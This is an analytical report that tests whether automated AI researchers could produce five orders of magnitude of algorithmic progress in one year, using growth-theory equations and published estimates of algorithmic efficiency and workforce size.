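# Whether automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year

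## The claim and the quantities behind it

AI systems improve partly because developers train them on more computer chips, and partly because researchers find better ways to train and run them. Forecasters call the gains from better methods algorithmic progress. People now do most of that research. If AI systems could do it instead, a developer could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and the methods those copies found would produce AI systems that are better at research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion".

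In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner quantified the idea in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of his long essay Situational Awareness. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and, earlier, on the economics of growth at Oxford and Columbia, according to the biography in a seminar notice, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He argues that many copies of such a system would deliver ten years of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, in a year or less.

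### The units

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A threefold gain is about 0.5 OOMs, a hundredfold gain is 2 OOMs and a 100,000-fold gain is 5. Successive gains multiply, so their OOMs can be added.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a new training method reaches the performance of last year's model with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen by one order of magnitude (OOM).

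Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses ten times as much computation and a method ten times as efficient raises effective compute a hundredfold. The resulting model should be about as good as one trained with the old method and a hundred times the original computation.

Aschenbrenner illustrates five orders of magnitude (OOMs) with the gap between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could barely count to five, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student because it outscored most of them on standard exams. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between the two models. Physical compute grew 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added 1 to 2 OOMs. He excludes "unhobbling"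 from this count, meaning changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step before it answers.

He forecasts a second jump of that size, starting from systems that already match expert AI researchers. He admits that the comparison with children is loose. Chips supplied most of the first jump, but algorithms alone would have to supply the second. An OOM of efficiency equals an OOM of chips by definition at the performance level where researchers measured it, but extending this to higher levels is an extrapolation.

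### The chain of reasoning

The argument runs in six steps.

1. A few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory sustain algorithmic progress of about 0.5 OOMs a year, or five OOMs a decade.
2. Once AI systems can do this work, the laboratory can run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers on its chips.
3. These automated researchers soon work at 10 times human speed and later at 100 times, in part because faster ways of running themselves are among the first things they look for.
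4. Research effort therefore rises about a million-fold.
5. Algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast.
6. Ten times 0.5 OOMs is five OOMs in a single year.

The figure in the fourth step is a round number. Aschenbrenner gives "more than 100,000x" in one place and a million times in another, and 100 million divided by a few hundred falls between the two. Neither figure includes the later gain in speed, which would multiply the increase by another 100 if all 100 million ran at 100 times human speed.

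Most of the judgement in the argument is in the fifth step, because no formula turns a million-fold increase in effort into a tenfold speed-up. Aschenbrenner accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments would waste most of the extra labour, but argues that automated researchers could surely use the available computing power at least ten times as effectively as people do. He calls the resulting tenfold speed-up conservative. An outside summary, *Situational Awareness Summarized*, objects that ten is an oddly specific result and asks why it isn't a century of progress in a year, or a millennium. Ten is best read as a minimum, the speed-up he thinks would remain after very heavily discounting the extra labour. It is also the smallest average speed-up that fits a decade of progress into a year.

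### Counting the researchers

The size of the automated workforce depends on how many copies the chips can run. *Counting AGIs*, a post that compares several such estimates, describes the method as dividing the available computing power by the amount one AI worker uses. Aschenbrenner does this calculation using prices. He assumes that by 2027 a leading developer will have tens of millions of chips equivalent to the Nvidia A100, each renting for about $1 an hour. In 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. He expects that price to hold for later models, because efficiency gains should offset their greater size. Thirty million chips would then produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives somewhat under 200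 million human-equivalents, and setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

The assumption about chips has held so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. The H100, a later Nvidia chip, does roughly the work of three A100s, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 5 million A100s in 2025. One more year of fourfold growth, the rate of 2024 and 2025, would bring it to 20 million.

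The figure of 100 tokens a minute is much less certain. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose earlier estimate appears in *Counting AGIs*, used 10 tokens a second, six times as many, and arrived at 300,000 copies of GPT-4. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI tried two conversions in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which turned OpenAI's estimated output of 19 trillion tokens a day into 80 million workers. It then looked at software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had timed people doing. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which made the same output equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

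The second conversion suits the argument better because it compares finished work with finished work. Using it in Aschenbrenner's calculation instead of 6,000 tokens an hour lowers his estimate from 100 million to between 600,000 and 6 million. Later models may need fewer tokens for a given task, but research is harder than most of the tasks in such tests. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

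Aschenbrenner borrows an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can exchange k³ parallel copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become a single copy 25 times as fast. If the originals ran at 5 times human speed, the fast copy runs at about 125 times human speed, and 100 million copies become about 800,000, which he rounds to a million. The exchange reduces total output by four-fifths. His calculation also seems to count the original speed twice, because 100 million human-equivalents at 5 times human speed are only 20 million copies, which would yield about 160,000 fast ones.

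In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a smaller count for the moment when AI first takes over all AI research. It guesses that there would be 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. Multiplying copies by speed gives a million human-equivalents.

These figures all measure hours of work, which are a poor guide to research output. A hundred million copies of one model would share its blind spots, and many would propose the same experiment. If a thousand copies contributed as much as one good researcher, 100 million copies would amount to 100,000 researchers, a few hundred times the present staff. Other advantages of automation would raise that number. Aschenbrenner points out that automated researchers could read every paper in the field and directly share what they learn,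 and that a laboratory would have to train only one before copying it. They would also work around the clock, so 100 million of them would work as many hours as about 400 million people on a forty-hour week.

A hundredfold larger workforce is therefore worth testing as a modest case alongside the million-fold one, and it falls within the range of later estimates. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers would be about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people employed by all the leading AI companies, and the bottom of its interval would be about 40 times. If a hundredfold increase were enough for a tenfold speed-up, the exact number of copies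 would hardly matter, but if it fell well short, the claim would depend on there being far more copies, which is the hardest part of the estimate to defend.

### The law of motion

To get from a number of researchers to a pace of progress, Aschenbrenner relies on semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics that he calls the standard model of technological progress. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research sector would make an economy grow faster. Charles Jones found that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. At its core is an equation for the production of ideas:

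dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology: in Jones's work the productivity of an economy, here algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises at a given moment.
- R is research effort, counted in human-researcher equivalents, whether people or AI systems do the work.
- λ (lambda) is the parallel-labour exponent. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another.
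- β (beta) is the idea-difficulty exponent. At β = 0, a constant staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.
- δ (delta) is a constant that fits the equation to the pace actually observed.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort: roughly, how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

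Some economists write the exponent 1 − β as φ (phi), and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that the two forms are equivalent. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional rate of progress, such as 0.5 OOMs a year. That rate rises with R^λ and falls with A^β. The speed-up from automation is the new rate divided by the old one.

In these terms, Aschenbrenner's scenario is a sudden jump in R, followed by a 100,000-fold rise in A within a year. The jump speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ. As A rises, progress then slows by an amount that depends on β, unless R keeps growing too. Theory doesn't determine either exponent, so researchers have to estimate both from past data.

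Jones built the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and a million-fold jump is far outside the data economists have fitted it to. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who apply it to software in *Estimating Idea Production*, point to another weakness, which is that an analyst who counts only researchers may overlook the computing power used for experiments, which also contributes to progress. In the equation above, that computing power is included only implicitly, in δ. If computing power grew alongside the research staff in the past but stays fixed while the staff multiplies, an estimate from past data will overstate what extra researchers can do.

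### The objections Aschenbrenner concedes

Situational Awareness includes a list of obstacles that could slow the process. Aschenbrenner thinks that none of them is likely to stop it.

- Experiments need computing power, and a larger research staff does not bring more of it; he considers this the most important obstacle.
- Some research tasks may resist automation for a time, and the people who still do them would hold back the rest.
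- A large training run takes months, which is a long time within a single year.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the extra researchers might do no more than keep progress at its present pace.
- Returns to research diminish, so an early burst of progress might soon fizzle out.
- Algorithmic efficiency has a physical ceiling, and five more OOMs might lie beyond it.

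## How fast AI algorithms have been improving

Ten years of algorithmic progress add up to five orders of magnitude (OOMs) only if efficiency rises by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or slightly more than threefold. Published estimates of the rate range from about 0.2 OOMs a year to well over 1, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Measuring efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much computation developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a particular test score. They count a training run's computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

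The researcher Anson Ho describes two common ways to measure algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The first is to choose one level of performance, plot the training computation of successive models that reach it, and read the rate of progress off the slope. These lines tend to rest on a handful of points, because developers often keep their training computation secret and tests quickly become too easy. Some of the lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The second is to fit an equation linking computation, release date and performance to all the models at once. This uses more data, but the rate will be wrong if the equation is. Such equations usually assume that a better algorithm reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale of training.

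The main historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard texts for testing how well a model predicts words. They fitted scaling laws, equations that relate a model's error to its size and training data, with an added term for steady exponential progress over time. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

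Halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain a year, or 0.45 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The interval around that estimate runs from 0.26 to 0.72 OOMs a year. A decade at the central rate gives 4.5 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's figure of five is a fair rounding.

The equation treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, but some plainly have better algorithms and data than others. Ho concedes this weakness. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

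### Later estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around the shortage of long-running tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), into a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The parameter k is the capability that extra computation buys by itself. To estimate it, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year, which is 0.77 OOMs.

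That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a 4-fold gain a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold (0 to 1.7 OOMs). The team distrusts the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold (0.95 OOMs).

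Informed guesses are similar. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested about 4-fold a year (0.6 OOMs), according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's own best guess, including improvements made after a model's initial training, is 10-fold a year (1.0 OOMs), with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold (0.3 to 1.7 OOMs). Research staffs also grew fast in recent years, so a higher recent rate does not necessarily mean that each researcher achieved more.

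### Catching up and pushing ahead

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed to match an existing model. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that this computation falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, or 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs.

A developer who is catching up can use help that the first developer didn't have, such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model for about 3% of its training computation. That is a gain of 1.5 OOMs in one step, but it was only possible because Google had already trained BERT. Synthetic data, which is training text that other models write, can help in a similar way.

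Automated researchers trying to build the most capable system yet would have no better model to imitate. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on the rate of progress at the frontier, which catch-up rates probably overstate. Distillation can't fully explain the fast estimates, though, since *Rosetta Stone* excluded distilled models and still arrived at an estimate of 6-fold. Benchmark tuning may also inflate the estimates, because some of the improvement it produces doesn't carry over to other work.

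### The cost of running a model

All of these figures concern training, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference, the computation a finished model uses to do its work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adopts an estimate of inference efficiency from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of what users pay for AI models. The study measures the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download and host. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware. With that part removed, the estimated computation needed fell 3.2-fold a year, which is 1.17 in natural logarithms or 0.51 OOMs.

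This is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate, but it rests on limited evidence from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.83 OOMs. Unadjusted prices fell far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Those declines partly reflect better hardware and changes in pricing. They also reflect more spending on training, since a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert computing time from other work to do that extra training.

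### How much of the gain is better data

Ho points out that a 10-fold efficiency gain each year looks suspicious when compared with actual models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold gain between them, but their designs don't differ enough to account for it.

Better training data could explain much of the difference. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. He also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, including new model designs and the methods that made reinforcement learning work on language models.

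In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of model recipe and training text, using one published recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, with a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency by 1.57-fold a year (0.20 OOMs). That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

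Their rate is less than half the historical estimate, and they give several reasons why it may be too low. Some methods only help at larger scales, and some of the most valuable methods made larger training runs possible without saving any computation on small runs. The experiment also left out synthetic data and data bought from experts. However, the gain from data could be smaller at the frontier, because careful filtering helps small models most, as they have little capacity to waste.

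The ten-years-in-one claim depends partly on whether automated researchers could keep improving the data as quickly as the algorithms. Better filtering of the web draws on a finite stock of text. Patel and Han relay an observation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that much past work on data consisted of trying a change and measuring the result, which AI systems could do very quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers stronger possible limits, such as the need to collect millions of examples of people doing each job, and concludes that they would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

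### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular innovations. They began with ablation experiments, training small models with and without a given improvement and comparing the computation needed to reach the same error. The improvements they tested included new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) and new ways of encoding word order. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

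The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave an expected 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of model the team started from, but a model that combined all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Allowances for better data and for methods the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the scale of training. They compared the Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models now use, with the LSTM, the standard design before it. In both cases, error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of the computation F:

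- LSTM: error above the minimum ∝ F^(−0.067)
- modern Transformer: error above the minimum ∝ F^(−0.093)

Because the Transformer's error falls more steeply, its advantage widens as training runs grow. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves to the scale of 2017 models gives a factor of about 77.

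Developers also benefited more at larger scales from changing how they split their computing budgets between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended training large models on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches perform similarly in small training runs, but DeepMind's does better in large ones.

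For 2023 models, trained with about 10²² FLOP, the team's reconstruction multiplies three factors:

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of the budget | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) over eleven years, an average of 0.32 OOMs a year. Two innovations account for 88% of it.

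These shares depend on a long extrapolation. The team's largest models had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 scale is about five orders of magnitude beyond its biggest LSTM runs. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter narrower or wider, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves anchored to the measurements. The team ran no experiments on data. It also stopped at innovations from 2023, so it missed the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It cites an estimate that this shift was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining computation, though reasoning models use much more computation whenever they run.

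The reconstruction may also understate the role of scale. The largest gain assumed to be the same at every scale is a factor of two from mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the model for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with computation.

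### A year with fixed hardware

If an innovation becomes more valuable as training runs grow, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from using more computation. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share the same modern design but are trained with about four times more computation each year, the historical growth rate. Compared with an LSTM, the models become 63% more efficient every year, or 0.21 OOMs, even though their design never changes. They show no further improvement over an ordinary Transformer after the initial gain.

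In the year that Aschenbrenner describes, research effort would grow enormously but the stock of chips would grow little, so the automatic part of the gain would largely disappear. Using figures from an earlier version of the same study, Forethought compares the gain between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in computation. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the growth that occurred, and would have risen 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains average 0.54 and 0.27 OOMs a year. At the lower rate, a decade of progress is 2.7 OOMs, a factor of about 500 instead of 100,000.

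Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so the result depends on whether the period studied includes a discovery of that size. The other innovations in the reconstruction for 2023 combine to a gain of about 9.6-fold, or only 0.16 OOMs a year over the six years after 2017. Better data would add as much as 0.18 OOMs a year if the gain Patel and Han measured in small models held at the frontier, for a total of about 0.34.

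Even with fixed hardware, a laboratory that already trains at a very large scale would get the full benefit of a scale-dependent method as soon as it found one. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, switching to it then would have brought an immediate gain of about 350-fold, or 2.5 OOMs. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may open up methods that were useless or invisible before, in which case the past is a poor guide to what automated researchers would find. Such methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, so finding them may take large ones.

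Recent evidence also suggests that scale doesn't explain all of the improvement. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of computation, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the difference implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs. Growth in computation can't explain this gain, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one test and doesn't separate better algorithms from better data.

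### The baseline

The estimates translate into very different lengths of time for five OOMs of progress.

| Estimate | What it measures | OOMs a year | Years to gain 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, public recipes and data | 0.20 | 26 |
| Forethought | Training, with computation fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.27 | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training, reconstructed at 2023 scale | 0.32 | 16 |
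| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training, 2012–2023 | 0.45 | 11 |
| Tadepalli | Inference at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 0.51 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, most capable models | 0.77 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, all training | 1.0 | 5 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 1.2–1.8 | 3–4 |

The rest of this report uses a baseline of 0.5 OOMs a year. This is close to the rate in the longest historical record and to the only estimate for inference, and it tests Aschenbrenner's claim using his own figure. For a year with fixed hardware, it is more likely to overstate than understate progress in pretraining algorithms alone, but improvements in data and later stages of training could make up the difference.

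Compressing ten years of progress into one takes a tenfold speed-up whatever the baseline, but the baseline determines how much progress those ten years contain. At 0.27 OOMs a year, a tenfold speed-up yields 2.7 OOMs in one year, roughly half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and reaching five OOMs in that time would take a more than eighteenfold speed-up. At 1 OOM a year, a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

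## What more researchers working in parallel add

Aschenbrenner expects research effort to rise a million-fold but claims only a tenfold speed-up in progress. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, ten times as many would be enough. Whether his claim is cautious depends largely on the parallel-labour exponent λ, which describes how quickly the benefit of adding researchers diminishes when they all work at the same time.

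### Why twice the staff is less than twice as fast

A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least double output by building a second factory identical to the first. Doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. If two teams run the same experiment and discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work and then combine the results.

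Two teams' work can overlap even when their methods differ, because both methods may remove the same inefficiency. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested overlapped in this way, so combining them gave a much smaller gain than their separate gains implied.

Some steps also have to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment often determines which one is worth running next. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory build robots faster. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

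Coordination takes up more time as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Splitting the team into groups avoids most of those conversations, but someone still has to assign the work, share the results and merge everyone's changes into one training recipe.

A larger staff also has to take on weaker projects, since a smaller one would already pursue the most promising ideas. Suppose a project's value is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, so that the hundredth-best project is worth a tenth as much as the best. The total value of the projects then grows roughly with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many projects produce roughly ten times as much progress, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. This loss comes from running many projects at once and is separate from the depletion of ideas over the years, which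 the idea-difficulty exponent β describes.

Economists call the combined penalty "stepping on toes", and Tadepalli uses that name for λ itself. Using a single exponent means assuming that every doubling of the staff raises the pace by the same percentage, whether the laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 200 or from 50 million to 100 million.

### The exponent that a tenfold speed-up requires

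If research effort rises N-fold while algorithmic efficiency has not yet changed, the law of motion gives

speed-up = N^λ

A tenfold speed-up from an N-fold increase in workforce requires λ to be at least 1/log₁₀N, which is 1/2 for a hundredfold increase and 1/6 for a millionfold increase.

A recent estimate falls between these two sizes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the increase would be roughly a thousandfold or more. For a thousandfold increase, the required exponent is 1/3.

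| λ | 100-fold workforce | 1,000-fold workforce | Million-fold workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times as fast | 8 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 126 times | 15,800 times |

These figures describe only the starting pace, before ideas get harder to find.

At λ = 1/6, doubling the staff would speed up research by just 12%. Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure therefore allows for a very severe penalty, if the workforce really does grow a million-fold. But the shortage of computing power for experiments also slows research, and the two limits together must not push the overall exponent below 1/6. With a hundredfold workforce, the margin is much smaller, and at λ = 0.3 the speed-up is less than half of what he needs.

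The largest figure in the table is a reason to doubt the equation. At 15,800 times the present pace, a laboratory would make a decade of progress in under six hours, which is too short for many experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner himself considers an overnight explosion implausible. With a million times as many researchers, either λ is far lower than 0.7 or something else limits progress.

### The values that modellers assume

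Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take off used λ = 0.7, which means that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 62%. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume 0.6, which gives a gain of 52%. They cite a meta-regression (a statistical analysis that pools many earlier studies) of stepping on toes in knowledge production generally, and warn that all their parameters are very uncertain.

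The historical record of AI can't supply a value by itself. Suppose that research effort has grown at a steady rate n and efficiency at a steady rate g. In the law of motion, g stays constant only if

λn = βg

The two growth rates therefore determine the ratio of λ to β, but not the value of either exponent. A history that fits λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 fits λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 equally well. The ratio is enough to answer some questions about long-run growth, but the immediate effect of a sudden jump in the workforce depends on λ itself. A hundredfold jump produces a fourfold speed-up if λ is 0.3 and a sixteenfold speed-up if λ is 0.6.

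To separate them, economists would need cases in which research effort changed abruptly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research "off the balanced growth path" (when growth is not steady) as future work.

AI researchers' own guesses are more direct but weak evidence. Davidson and Houlden draw on interviews with five researchers about a laboratory in which AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The interviewees' estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5-fold. Davidson and Houlden double the mean to 10-fold for software because they assume that software accounts for half of AI progress.

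A 10-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an overall exponent of 0.34. With that exponent, 100 times the workforce gives a speed-up of just under five, and a million times gives about 108. The exponent isn't an estimate of λ, because the question mixed extra copies with extra speed and the answers should also reflect limits on computing power. It is also very weak evidence, since it comes from five people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen.

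Chan and colleagues suggest considering the loss of research labor. They think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast. If λ were 1/6, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff would keep 68% of its pace, while at 0.5 it would keep 32%. If 68% seems too high, that is a reason to think λ is well above 1/6 near the present size of laboratories. The argument is weaker for much larger workforces, because we can infer little about the value of the hundred-millionth researcher from the value of the existing staff.

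### More copies or faster copies

A researcher who works ten times as fast is more useful than ten researchers working side by side. The fast researcher can finish one step, learn from it and begin the next, and has no colleagues to duplicate. If n is the increase in the number of researchers and s is the increase in their speed, a simple version of the model gives

speed-up = s · n^λ

Speed escapes the parallel penalty entirely, although a fast researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish.

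The required exponents of 1/2 and 1/6 assume that all the extra effort comes from more copies working at human speed. If a hundredfold increase instead came from ten times as many researchers, each working ten times as fast, the speed-up before accounting for any waiting would be 20-fold even at λ = 0.3, compared with 4-fold from copies alone. Two workforces with the same number of human-equivalents can therefore differ fivefold in pace.

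Davidson and Houlden raise the contribution of labour to the power 0.5 to account for waiting on experiments, since the supply of computing power for them is fixed. With 30 times as many copies, progress is then 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, times as fast. With copies that think 30 times as fast, progress is 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Both changes together make progress 15 times as fast, and most of that speed-up comes from faster thinking.

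With these values, the overall exponent for extra copies alone is 0.3, so the first row of the table above also gives the result of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions for copies at human speed. A million-fold larger workforce would still easily exceed a tenfold speedup, but a hundredfold larger one would fall short.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests exchanging about 100 million copies at 5 times human speed for about 1 million at around 100 times, using Steinhardt's rate of k³ copies for one that is k² times as fast. The formula above shows when this would speed up research despite the loss of total output. The gain in speed is k² and the loss from having fewer copies is k^(3λ), so the pace changes by a factor of

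k^(2 − 3λ)

The exchange speeds up research whenever λ is below 2/3. With k = 5, it makes research 2.2 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and almost 6 times as fast at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.7, it slows research by about 15%. A developer facing a severe parallel penalty could therefore recover part of the loss by running fewer, faster researchers, as long as experiments could keep up with them.

Better algorithms could also speed up the models without this sacrifice. Aschenbrenner points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast with similar results on reasoning tests. If automated researchers quickly found a further 10-fold or 100-fold gain, as he expects, the tenfold speed-up in research would depend much less on λ and much more on how long experiments take.

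### What copying and shared context would fix

Human organisations may be a poor guide to the parallel penalty among AI systems. Aschenbrenner expects a smaller penalty, because a laboratory could train one AI researcher and copy it instead of onboarding 100 million recruits. The copies could also share context (the information each is working with) and perhaps their internal representations. They would have no office politics, and each could hold the laboratory's entire codebase in its context.

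Copying eliminates almost all the work of onboarding. Shared records should also prevent much accidental duplication, since every copy could check whether another had already run an experiment. Coordination would be easier but would still take work. At Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of 6,000 tokens an hour, 100 million human-equivalents would write 600 billion tokens an hour, far more than any one of them could read, so they would need ways to decide which results matter and who should see them. Aschenbrenner allows for "hiccups in coordinating a giant organization of automated researchers" in the year or so before full automation.

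Shared blind spots would still lead copies to duplicate one another's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says copies of today's models vary much less in their thinking than the members of a human team of the same size. He expects that developers will eventually be able to correct this by fine-tuning copies differently or letting them learn from different experience, and he thinks AI teams could end up more varied than human ones.

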